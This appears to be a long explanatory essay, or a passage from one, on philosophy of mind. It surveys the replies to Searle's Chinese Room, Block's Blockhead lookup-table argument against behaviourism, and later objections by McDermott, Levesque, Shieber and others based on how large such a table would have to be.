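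Searle made two points against the robot reply. The first was that it gives up strong AI, because anyone who thinks the program needs a camera and legs has conceded that the program isn't enough. He was right, and many of the critics agree. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, and Crane accepted that the room alone couldn't understand Chinese. They were defending a different theory, that a program together with the right connections to the world produces understanding.

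Searle's second point against that theory was that the new symbols mean no more to the operator than the old ones did. Fodor replied that this shows only that a connection through a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, not that every kind is wrong. But he also admitted that no one knew what the right kind was, so for now his reply describes a theory that somebody might one day produce.

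Harnad thought Searle had refuted the systems reply. But he also thought that if a robot could recognise and handle the things its symbols refer to, those symbols would be "grounded" and immune to Searle's argument. So he wanted a harder test than Turing's, one that included what a system could do with objects. By 2012 he was arguing that even such a robot would lack the feeling of understanding.

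Fodor later went further and argued that the operator isn't running the program at all, because in a genuine case one symbol must directly cause the next, without a person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms. Hayes defended a similar view in the symposium. He argued that a computer's circuits make it do what the program specifies, whereas the operator reads the rules, understands them and chooses to obey, and could stop at any time. If Hayes is right, all of Searle's versions fail, because none of them contains anyone who runs the program without understanding Chinese.

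Perlis pointed out that we can also interrupt a computer halfway through a program, and we don't conclude that it was never running one. Harnad asked whether it matters if a finger or a motor moves the beads on an abacus, provided that they move in the right order for the right reasons. These replies are fairly convincing, since someone doing long multiplication on paper is surely using the same method as a machine that follows the same steps. But Hayes had a serious reason for his view. Computers interest theorists of mind because they show how something without a mind could handle symbols sensibly, and an explanation that relies on a little man who can read loses that advantage.

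### A speaker's brain in water pipes

A robot with an excellent rulebook might still fail French's questions about names for teddy bears, which depend on associations that people pick up over a lifetime. The brain simulator reply, which Searle attributes to people at Berkeley and MIT, offers a way to copy these associations without listing them. The program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. This simulation takes the place of general information about restaurants. If the copy is good enough, it should rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name the way she would, and it should also give her answer when asked what she had for breakfast. Supporters of the reply ask how anyone could deny that this machine understands the story without also denying that she does.

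Searle thought this reply was odd coming from a believer in strong AI, whose appeal had been that the mind is like a program and the brain is like the hardware, so we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. But he also changed the example to meet the reply. The operator now works an enormous set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up in an English manual which valves to open and close, and once he has turned them, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone suggests that the two together do, he answered, the man can in principle learn the layout and imagine all the valves turning. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but leaves out what matters about the brain,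 its power to cause mental states.

The pipes provide weaker evidence than the original room. There, we could appeal to the operator, who would tell us he didn't understand Chinese. But now he only operates valves, so no theory would lead us to expect him to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the case now rests on our sense that waterworks don't understand things. Kurzweil pointed out that brains seem no more capable of understanding when described this way, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that don't mean anything by themselves.

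The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the original room didn't understand Chinese, but thought this was because it worked in the wrong way. They proposed something more like a brain, with a huge number of people working at once, each doing a tiny part of the processing. We shouldn't expect any of them to understand the conversation. In the Churchlands' words, "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each following a few rules. He found it obvious that they didn't understand Chinese, individually or collectively.

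The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose enlarged the gymnasium to the size of India and used it against the virtual mind reply. He found it very implausible that a person could, by carrying out the procedure, produce a disembodied understanding that "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness".

Cole had already described a case that makes this reaction hard to trust. Suppose each of your neurons were conscious and fully aware of the chemicals it received and released. Your neurons might well find it absurd that these exchanges could add up to someone who understood English. They would be wrong, because you do understand English. So we should expect the parts of a system to react as Penrose did even when the whole system understands. This doesn't show that the gymnasium understands anything, but it makes Penrose's reaction weak evidence either way.

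### All three at once

In the combination reply, a robot has a brain-shaped computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The reply's supporters ask us to consider the robot as one unified system. A judge could show it photographs, invite it to dinner, ask it about Flugly or set fire to the curtains, and none of these tests would distinguish it from a native speaker.

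Searle granted that we would credit this robot with understanding until we knew how it worked. He added that the simulated brain plays no part in that judgement, because we would go by the robot's looks and behaviour without checking what was in its head. If we then found a man inside, matching symbols he couldn't read, Searle thought we would see the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Searle's reasoning as "zero times three is naught". If a system, a body and a simulated brain each fail to provide understanding, then all three together will fail too. That doesn't follow in general. No single part of a bicycle will carry you down the road, but the assembled bicycle will. Searle's better argument is that once we can explain everything the robot does by a program, we no longer need to suppose that it understands anything.

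This argument has a difficulty too, because neuroscientists may one day explain everything you do in terms of your neurons, and no one would then conclude that you had never understood anything. Searle would reply that you are made of the right material. He said that we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. Only the second reason separates you from the robot, so the argument now depends largely on whether the material matters. People also might not change their minds when they learned the truth about the robot. Steven Pinker recalled another fictional case, an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a man knows from the start that his companion is an android and falls in love with her anyway.

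### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

These versions all start with a machine and make it more like a person, but in 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn started with a person. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of your brain cells with chips, each of which would respond to every possible history of inputs just as the original cell would have. You would go on talking exactly as before. But if Searle was right, Pylyshyn suggested, "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", and your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make.

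The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the Chinese Room through a patient called Otto, whose disease destroys his neurons one at a time. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, with tiny wires that pick up the signals the old one received. Whenever these signals arrive, a light comes on in Searle's room. He works valves and switches according to a program, and a radio signal makes the artificial neuron release the same chemicals the real one would have. Neither Searle nor Otto knows about the arrangement. The disease progresses until Searle is running a large part of Otto's brain. If he does it perfectly, Otto's behaviour never changes, and the encyclopedia asks whether Otto himself would notice anything, and if so, when and why.

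Otto understood his own language before he got ill. If he doesn't understand it by the end, he must have lost that understanding either all at once or gradually. He could have lost it all at once, but it is hard to believe that one neuron among billions could make so much difference. If he lost it gradually, then for a time he only half understood conversations that he seemed to follow perfectly, and he couldn't have told anyone because his mouth and hands were getting the same signals as ever. The remaining possibility is that he still understands everything, although the man running his neurons has no idea what Otto is talking about. This is very close to the systems reply to the Chinese Room.

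Searle can accept this last possibility, because he allowed that even Martians made of different stuff might have minds. He can say that Otto still understands if the artificial neurons have the same power to cause mental states as the real ones, but not if they merely pass on the right signals. Both answers are consistent, but Otto would behave the same way at every stage under either. A judge could at least try asking the memorising operator in English what was going on. Otto's doctors can only ask Otto, who will say that he understands them perfectly well, just as he would have before the first operation.

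## Could stored answers alone pass every conversational test?

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that does almost no work, unlike Searle's operator, who has many symbols to match or valves to turn. The machine holds a conversation by finding each of its remarks in a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. Because the table contains whole conversations, the machine can answer questions that could not be answered from a phrase book, such as what the judge asked first.

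The idea is older than Block's paper. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that someone could in principle design a machine with a complete set of responses to all possible inputs. The machine would look up each reply in a "dictionary", based on the latest remark and everything said before it. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not fit our usual idea of it. Copeland quotes them in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper and replies that Turing never offered a definition. Turing allowed that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail his test, which couldn't happen if thinking meant passing the test.

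Copeland seems to be right about Turing. But Block's argument doesn't depend on what Turing meant, because Block attacks a behaviourist definition that he himself first repaired.

### From a judge to a capacity

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. On the crudest behaviourist view, a machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test when someone gives it one. This makes the test infallible, so it would be absurd to wonder whether a machine had passed by luck or failed because of a fault. Block therefore replaces passing the test with a disposition to pass it, which a machine that passes by luck can lack.

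The result of a conversational test also depends on the judge, but whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are. An expert might recognise an intelligent machine by its style and fail it, while other judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block recalls refereeing a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum in which five of the ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human.

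So Block removes the judge. He supposes that behaviourists could define a "sensible" reply, given the conversation so far, without using mental terms. He doubts this but grants it, because he thinks their definition of intelligence fails anyway. On that definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the disposition to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal inputs, "whatever they may be". The system must therefore be ready for anything the judge could have said, including questions no one thought to ask.

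Philosophers already had objections to behaviourism, and Block checks whether any of them defeats this definition. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had argued that what a desire makes you do depends on your other mental states. If you want an ice cream, you will take one you are offered only if you believe it is ice cream and don't mind owing a favour, so we can't define the desire by behaviour alone. Other critics pointed to paralysed people, who can be in pain without being disposed to wince, and to perfect actors, who could hide a pain or fake one.

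These cases show that a thinking being might not be disposed to talk sensibly, because it might be paralysed or prefer to look stupid. They don't show that anything could have the disposition without thinking, so the disposition could still be sufficient for intelligence even if it isn't necessary. Someone who isn't in pain can groan convincingly if they want to badly enough, but it is much harder to see how something with no intelligence could want to seem intelligent and succeed, whatever the judge brought up.

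Block then removes the remaining problem by changing "disposition" to "capacity". We can roughly describe a disposition by a list of conditionals, each giving the output that follows a certain input. For a capacity, the conditionals also mention the system's internal state, such as "if the machine's fuses are intact, this input leads to that output". A paralysed speaker and a clever person who plays dumb both keep the capacity to reply sensibly, so they are no longer counterexamples. A strict behaviourist might think that mentioning internal states concedes too much, but Block accepts this because he wants to show that even this generous definition fails.

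### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. There is a limit to how fast people can type, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so only finitely many strings of sentences could be typed in that time. In some of these strings, every even-numbered sentence is a sensible contribution to a conversation, even if the odd-numbered ones are nonsense. Block imagines a very large and clever team of programmers who list all the strings of this kind. (No one could store so many, but he replies that his argument needs the machine to be only logically possible.)

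The machine then does the same thing at every turn:

1. It takes everything that both sides have typed so far.
2. It finds the stored strings that begin with exactly those sentences.
3. It picks one of these strings at random and types the next sentence in it.

A list of four strings is enough to show how this works. The judge's sentences are the odd-numbered ones.

| String | Stored sentences, in order |
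|---|---|
| A | Do you have any pets? / Yes, a cat. / What's his name? / Milo. / What was my first question? / You asked if I had any pets. |
| B | Do you have any pets? / Yes, a cat. / Is he friendly? / Only at mealtimes. / Does he bite? / He bit the vet. |
| C | Do you have any pets? / No, I'm allergic. / What's his name? / Whose name? / Your cat's. / I don't have a cat. |
| D | Do you like soup? / Not in summer. / What's his name? / Who do you mean? / Never mind. / All right. |

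The judge types, "Do you have any pets?" Strings A, B and C all begin with this question. Suppose the machine picks B and types its next line, "Yes, a cat." The judge then asks, "What's his name?" B continues differently, but A begins with the same three lines as the conversation, so the machine types A's next line, "Milo." When the judge asks, "What was my first question?", A is the only string that still matches the conversation, and the machine replies, "You asked if I had any pets."

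The machine got the pronoun right and passed the memory test that a phrase book fails. Its only record of having claimed to own a cat is the transcript. It matches the transcript sentence by sentence against its stored strings, and halfway through it switched from one string to another. This short list has no reply to "Do you keep goldfish?", but the full list would cover every sentence the judge could type, including misspelled ones.

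Block also describes a more economical version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge could make next, and so on, like the branches of a tree. He suggests that they choose replies by imagining a particular person, such as his aunt. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might say, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge types a row of x's and y's, she might say that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. To handle questions about this week's news, the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

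The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that the table would also have to store the timing of every character. In his example, the aunt would probably take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge who timed her answers would be suspicious if she didn't.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the behaviourist's definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call it Blockhead, a name Block credits to a 1993 work by Frank Jackson.

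### Psychologism and the Martians

If Blockhead isn't intelligent, then no capacity for verbal behaviour is enough for intelligence. Two systems could respond identically to everything a judge asked or might have asked, even though only one of them was thinking. Block calls this view psychologism. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what kind of internal information processing produces it.

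Block uses imaginary Martians to show that a mind needn't work the way ours does. We learn their languages, trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals, and we can't tell their behaviour from a human's. Psychologists from the two planets then find that Martian and human minds work very differently. They differ in the way that two machines for drawing conclusions from English sentences might. One machine applies its rules directly to the English, while the other first translates each sentence into a logical notation, which is extra work but makes the rules simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide from this difference that the Martians weren't intelligent.

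Psychologism allows for this because it rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour. Similarly, you can deny that a photocopy is a drawing without claiming that every drawing must be in pencil.

Block admits that he can't say exactly what Blockhead lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, and suggests that this may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't think he needs a better account, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having our own theory of life. This is a fair defence, provided we can be about as sure that Blockhead isn't intelligent as we are that paper clips aren't alive.

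### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that the only intelligence Blockhead displays belongs to its programmers. He doesn't think this is true of every machine that people design. If the designers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as yours is your own although your parents contributed a lot to it. But when Blockhead makes a clever pun, an identifiable programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

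Critics might also complain that Block is changing the meaning of "intelligent", because we normally judge intelligence by what people can do, and he has added a condition about what happens inside them. He responds with the story of Jones, who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn how Jones did it, we stop thinking of him as a genius, and we don't have to redefine "genius" to do so. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence always allowed for misleading performances.

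The chess story doesn't quite establish what Block needs. A behaviourist can say that Jones never had the capacity to play good chess, because he would lose to either grandmaster if you took away the other board. No question the judge could type within the hour would expose Blockhead in that way. The story does show that we can reasonably change our minds when we discover someone's method, but we still need a reason to think Blockhead's method is the wrong kind.

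Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He makes clear in a footnote that the reason isn't that its answers come from someone else. If the same table had arisen by cosmic accident, no programmers could take the credit, but the machine would still only be matching a transcript and typing the next line.

### Could the fault be in what it says?

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Blockhead isn't intelligent, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not the processes behind it. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, the processes inside may be chaotic.

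This works only if Blockhead's behaviour differs from an intelligent person's, and it does in some ways. The strings run out after an hour, whereas a person could go on talking. Two judges who asked the same questions might get the same answers word for word. McDermott points out that the argument therefore needs a fixed time limit and judges who can't compare the answers they get. Blockhead also does nothing except type, so its remarks about Milo have no connection with feeding or stroking a cat.

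The time limit doesn't seem to be what makes Blockhead unintelligent. If the programmers stored two hours of conversation instead of one, the machine would last longer without becoming any cleverer. Repetition isn't a convincing explanation either, since we would still think a woman was intelligent if she repeated herself because she forgot each judge as soon as he left. The missing cat is a better explanation, because many philosophers think that words get their meaning from their place in the rest of our lives. But Block believes that programmers could in principle extend the table to cover everything a body does, and a robot that stroked its cat by looking up each movement would seem no more intelligent than Blockhead.

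We also change our minds about Blockhead as soon as we learn how it works, before anyone has pointed out a flaw in its conversation. That favours Block's explanation over Ben-Yami's.

### McDermott's unrolled aunt

McDermott doubts that Blockhead is unintelligent, although he concedes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it. He thinks some of them are really imagining a chatbot with a few extra tricks. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. A programmer would be tempted to have the machine store the name and insert it when needed, instead of writing separate conversations for every other name. But with enough shortcuts like this, the machine would no longer be a table of stored conversations, and someone would need a new argument that it wasn't intelligent. McDermott therefore insists that the table must list every case separately.

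McDermott also objects that people wrote Blockhead's answers. If an actor answered the judge's questions live, in the character of Block's aunt, this would obviously be cheating, because the judge would be talking to the actor. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors each recorded a reply to one of the things the judge might say next, and a machine played back whichever recording fit. The judge would still be talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually record every possible conversation before the judge arrived. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. If he is right, Blockhead only transmits other people's intelligence, and behaviourists needn't credit it with any capacity of its own.

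Block had already considered a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies to whatever you say. In his view, the radio differs from Blockhead because the person at the other end has to hear your question, whereas the people who wrote Blockhead's replies never receive what you type and could all be dead by then. It seems natural to say that the machine itself can answer you, even if it has no idea what it is saying. This is even clearer for a table that appears by cosmic accident, because no one wrote its replies. McDermott accepts that such a table is conceivable, though preposterously unlikely.

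McDermott has another way to produce the table, which doesn't need actors or luck. Suppose a program could model the aunt's mind accurately enough to have her beliefs and intelligence, leaving aside conscious experience. The program waits for a remark, works out a reply from what it knows, updates its knowledge, and waits again. Software that prepares programs to run often speeds them up by doing some of the calculations in advance, and McDermott shows that you could do this for the whole conversation. You make a separate branch for each thing the judge could say first and work out the reply in each one. You then do the same for everything the judge could say second, and so on until you have filled the hour.

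The program starts with a record that the aunt's husband is called Herb, but by the end it no longer needs the record, because the name "Herb" already appears in every reply that calls for it. The result is equivalent to Blockhead. No step changes what the program would say, and carrying out the steps takes no intelligence. McDermott can't find a point at which the program stopped being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

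This resembles the story of Otto, whose surgeons replace his neurons one at a time, but Otto's artificial neurons have to work while he is talking, whereas McDermott's steps move the work to before the conversation. Making the table involves running the model of the aunt on every remark she could hear, so any thinking happens then, and the finished machine plays back the results. That seems very similar to recording the actors. If a recording of the actors only transmits their intelligence, it is hard to see why a recording of the model should have intelligence of its own.

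McDermott also argues that a computer running for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, and that one modelling a person would almost certainly never return to the same state. We could therefore draw everything that even a very clever program might do in that hour as a branching tree like Block's. The tree wouldn't show how the program gets from one branch to the next, so a machine isn't trivial just because it has such a tree. But this doesn't help the behaviourist much, because a machine that reasons its way along the tree would behave identically to one that looks up each step, and they would still differ in just the way Block thinks matters.

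### How did the table come to be right?

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks whether these tables, which he calls GLUTs ("Giant Lookup Tables"), would be conscious, rather than whether they would be intelligent. He points out that a table that matched a human's responses would be extraordinarily improbable, so we should ask where it came from.

If someone calculated the table from a complete description of a human brain, Yudkowsky says, the talk comes from a conscious process, and the table passes it on much as a mobile phone passes on a caller's words. If someone instead generated a vast number of tables at random and picked one that sounded human, then whatever did the picking was probably conscious, and it explains why the table sounds human. Finally, someone might have picked the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky thinks that this table wouldn't be conscious,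 because there must be "more to it than inputs and outputs".

Yudkowsky's view of the lucky table is very close to Block's view of the one produced by a cosmic accident, and neither thinks the right answers are enough. But Yudkowsky's question matters for what a judge can infer. After an hour of good conversation with Blockhead, the judge has excellent grounds for believing that something intelligent helped to produce it, because luck is such a bad explanation. The judge can't tell from the replies whether that intelligence is at work now or finished years ago.

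### Blockhead and the Chinese Room

Searle relies on an operator who can tell us that he doesn't understand Chinese. Blockhead has no one inside to ask, so Block can't appeal to such testimony, but he also avoids the objection that it came from the wrong source. McDermott makes a similar objection to Block's supporters. He says they focus on the simple lookup routine, as if it were a person, when they should consider the table as a whole, and he thinks the Chinese Room involves the same mistake. But Block was judging the whole machine, which leaves nearly all of its table unused each time it finds and types a line, however large the table is.

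Block's argument and Searle's also have different targets. Block's is an objection to behaviourists who identify intelligence with the capacity to converse. It is not an objection to strong AI, which requires the *right* program, because defenders of strong AI can agree that a list of stored replies is the wrong one. Rey's complaint that his theory wasn't committed to a "conversation manual" failed as a reply to Searle, but it is a good answer to anyone who uses Blockhead against functionalism. Functionalism requires that a belief about Milo be able to affect other beliefs, and Blockhead has no such belief. Block still hoped to encourage people who doubted functionalism, because if he was right, its defenders could no longer say that an internal difference doesn't matter so long as it never affects behaviour.

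Block's paper also contains a sort of Chinese Room in reverse. A robot that looks and acts like you has a tiny man in its head, who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese that describes how your mind works. When someone asks in English who your favourite philosopher is, the man works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and gets the robot to make it, although he understands neither the question nor the answer. Block doubts that this robot thinks.

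Searle would draw the same conclusion about any program that the little man could run. Block claims that some such systems are intelligent, even though the person inside only handles symbols. He thinks this one isn't, because its states aren't causally related in the way our mental states are. If that is the right test, we can't judge the original room until we know more about its rulebook. Searle tells us only that the rulebook produces the right answers, which Blockhead's table would also do.

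## Does it matter that such a table could not be built?

Blockhead, which converses by looking up each reply in a table of whole conversations, would need more storage than the universe could hold. Some computer scientists think this rescues the Turing test, because nothing that passes a real one could be a Blockhead. Block thinks it makes no difference, because his argument requires only that we can describe such a machine without contradiction. Both sides can be right, because Block is asking what intelligence is, while the computer scientists are asking what we should conclude about something that has passed a test.

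### How fast the table grows

Suppose that at each point in a conversation, ten different words could sensibly come next. That makes ten possible conversations of one word, a hundred of two words and a thousand of three. At eighty words there are 10^80 (a 1 followed by eighty zeros), which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table that stored each conversation on a single atom would therefore run out of atoms at the eighty-first word, less than twenty-five seconds into a conversation at 200 words a minute.

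Ten is a guess, but a smaller number wouldn't help much. With only two choices for each word, the number of conversations would pass 10^80 at the 266th word.

Block did a similar calculation. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's test would take about a hundred sentences. This gives 10^1500 strings. The branching-tree version of his machine needs fewer, because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half the sentences, the total falls to about 10^750, which is still impractical.

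### The Summation Room

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque used the size of such tables against Searle's claim that an operator who memorised the rulebook still wouldn't understand Chinese. Levesque pointed out that this depends on the book. If the book taught the operator to translate the questions into English and his replies back into Chinese, he would learn Chinese by memorising it. Searle's claim requires a book that produces perfect answers without teaching its reader Chinese, and Levesque argued that no such book exists.

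Nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would look like, so Levesque switched to arithmetic. In his Summation Room, someone who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total.

One way to do this is with Book A, which has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels. The reader follows his list of numbers to a single entry and copies out the figure there, which is always the right total. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person isn't adding, any more than if he had phoned a friend for the answer. Memorising the book wouldn't change that.

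Book A would need 10^200 entries, which casts doubt on the support it seems to give Searle. Levesque says the universe has only about 10^100 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 numbers. The usual estimate is far lower, at 10^80 atoms, which strengthens his point because each atom would then have to hold 10^120. A partial table would not work either. Levesque thought 10^20 entries was about the most anyone could store at the time, and a random list would have a one in 10^180 chance of being among them.

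Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains four short procedures:

1. Look up two single digits in a ten-by-ten table, which gives a two-digit answer. For 7 and 5, the answer is 12.
2. Combine a single digit with a three-digit number by using the table three times, carrying a digit to the left where necessary.
3. Go down a column of digits, using procedure 2 on each of them to keep a running total.
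4. Work through the columns from right to left. After each column, write down the last digit of the running total and start the next column with the other two digits. After the leftmost column, write down the whole running total.

Levesque wrote these for twenty ten-digit numbers, but we can use them on a smaller sum, such as 47 + 85 + 69.

| Column | Running total at the start | Running total after each digit | What the reader writes |
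|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 7, 5, 9 | 000 | 007, 012, 021 | 1 |
| Left: 4, 8, 6 | 002 | 006, 014, 020 | 020, to the left of the 1 |

The reader ends up with 0201, and the correct total is 201. To get from 012 to 021, he looks up 9 and 2 and finds 11. He keeps the right-hand 1 as his last digit, then looks up the other 1 with the 1 in the middle of 012. This gives 02, so his middle digit is 2. Finally he looks up 0 and 0, which gives 00, so his first digit is 0. He never needs to know that 9 is more than 2, or even that these marks are numbers.

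### Can someone who memorises Book B add?

Levesque says that the reader can add. He breaks the numbers into parts, works on the parts and combines the results, much as children learn to do at school. He doesn't look up totals, because the book contains none. With about one more page, the book would work for lists of any length and numbers of any size, whereas Book A has a fixed number of pages and can't be extended in this way. Levesque thinks that this general competence is what we usually mean by knowing how to add.

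He accepts that a method can use tables and still be addition. One variant of Book B handles digits in pairs, using a table with a hundred rows and a hundred columns. Another uses a device that stores all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers. He counts both as addition because the reader still has to break up the list and combine the results. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would supply the answer in one step, and someone who had memorised everything in it still wouldn't know how to add.

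Levesque considers the objection that some other book might produce the totals by a trick. He replies that once the table is too big to store, the only alternative is to break the numbers into parts and combine the results. If a procedure does that for any list, without outside help, he would call it addition, however strange it looked. His example is a fast way to multiply, discovered in 1962, which is very different from the usual method but is still multiplication.

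Levesque thinks even the Summation Room's task is impossible to fake, though the room only has to produce a 12-character reply to a single 200-character message. An unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex, so he finds it "ludicrous" to suppose that a trick or a lookup table could produce one. If Searle wants us to imagine a book that lets someone hold such a conversation without teaching them Chinese, Levesque thinks Searle should explain why Chinese would be easier to fake than addition.

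Levesque's argument is a good one against a rulebook of stored answers, but Searle's rulebook was more like Book B. Levesque can call any procedure that works out the totals "addition" because adding is largely a matter of getting the totals right. The equivalent claim about Chinese would be that any procedure that works out good replies, without looking them up, counts as understanding Chinese. That is very close to strong AI, the view in dispute.

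Levesque also concedes, in Searle's favour, that someone who has memorised Book B may not realise that he is adding. The book could use unfamiliar symbols in place of digits, and the reader might never have heard of addition. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French but does not know that it is Alice's first language, and so does not realise that he knows how to speak her first language.

But Bob knows what his French sentences mean and lacks only a fact about Alice. The reader of the disguised Book B doesn't know that his symbols stand for numbers, so he couldn't use them to work out how many sheep are in three fields. Kaernbach's participants were in a similar position with their letters. The reader has certainly acquired a skill, and if understanding is a competence, he may have some understanding. Searle's operator could acquire a much more impressive skill with Chinese symbols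 and still not know that any of them had to do with hamburgers.

### What a judge can learn in a minute

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber bases an objection to Block on the size of the table. He accepts that Blockhead is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a judge who accepts overwhelming odds instead of certainty can learn a lot about how a machine works just by talking to it.

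Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose you have drawings of two huge networks of dots and lines, and a friend claims that they are different networks, not the same one drawn in two ways. You can't check this yourself, so you secretly pick one at random, redraw it with the dots scrambled, and ask your friend which one you started from. If the networks differ and he can tell them apart, he will always answer correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, you have very little reason to doubt him, even though you haven't seen a proof in the ordinary sense.

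A judge in a Turing test also asks questions that the machine can't predict, and they are a sample of everything she could have asked. Shieber suggests that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. Suppose the judge chooses *k* conversations at random and passes the machine if it does well in at least three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity will pass is then less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and one in 10^27 for a thousand. (Real judges don't choose at random, and most of what anyone could type is gibberish, so we shouldn't take the exact odds too seriously.)

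This deals with luck, such as a monkey that happens to hit the right keys. To rule out memorising, Shieber also needs a limit on storage. A machine that has memorised its replies needs entries for a large share of the conversations the judge could have had, and the number of possible conversations multiplies with every word. He generously assumes that the machine can use the whole accessible universe and store one bit (a single yes or no) in every cube about 10^-35 metres across. That comes to 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

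He estimates that each word of English carries about five bits of information, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely options. At that rate, the machine runs out of storage after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the machine would last for only about 800 words, or four minutes.

Shieber later added, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), that the machine has to fetch its answers in time. A bigger machine can store more answers, but signals take longer to cross it. His earlier method gives a limit of about 37 seconds of conversation, and making the universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the speed of light lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, and the age of the universe then no longer matters. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density,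 a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits this machine but not the bigger ones.

If the judge chooses her questions freely, these calculations give her excellent reason to believe that a machine that keeps answering them isn't reading from a complete table. Shieber points out that someone who only reads the transcript doesn't get the same assurance, because the judge might have kept to topics she knew the machine could handle.

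### A changing world and endless sums

Virginia Savova and Leonid Peshkin objected to Block's table in 2007 for another reason. According to Levesque, they argued that the right entries depend on the natural, social and cultural environment, so no one can fix them in advance. For example, a joke that was harmless when the programmers wrote it might be offensive ten years later, and the programmers couldn't have stored a sensible remark about the result of an election that hadn't happened yet.

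Block suggests that the programmers could make the machine simulate a Robinson Crusoe who hasn't heard the news, or update it periodically. Either would probably do for a one-hour test, because someone can be intelligent and know nothing about current events. Savova and Peshkin's objection is more serious for a machine that has to get by in society for decades. But even then, it shows only that nobody would know what to put in the table, not that the right table is impossible, since a table that arose by cosmic accident could be right about next year's election by luck.

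Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that arithmetic alone rules out a table. A Chinese speaker can ask the room to add or multiply any two numbers, so there are infinitely many possible problems. A finite rulebook can't list them all, so it must contain a general method.

The argument works if the judge can ask sums of any length. But a time limit makes the list of sums finite, as it does with Blockhead's conversations, and a human couldn't do most of the very long ones anyway. Choi acknowledges that Block's challenge appears to hold when the conversation has a fixed length, and then considers how much storage the table would need. If a conversation is 100 words long and each word can be any of 10,000, a table with one entry per conversation would have 10^400 entries.

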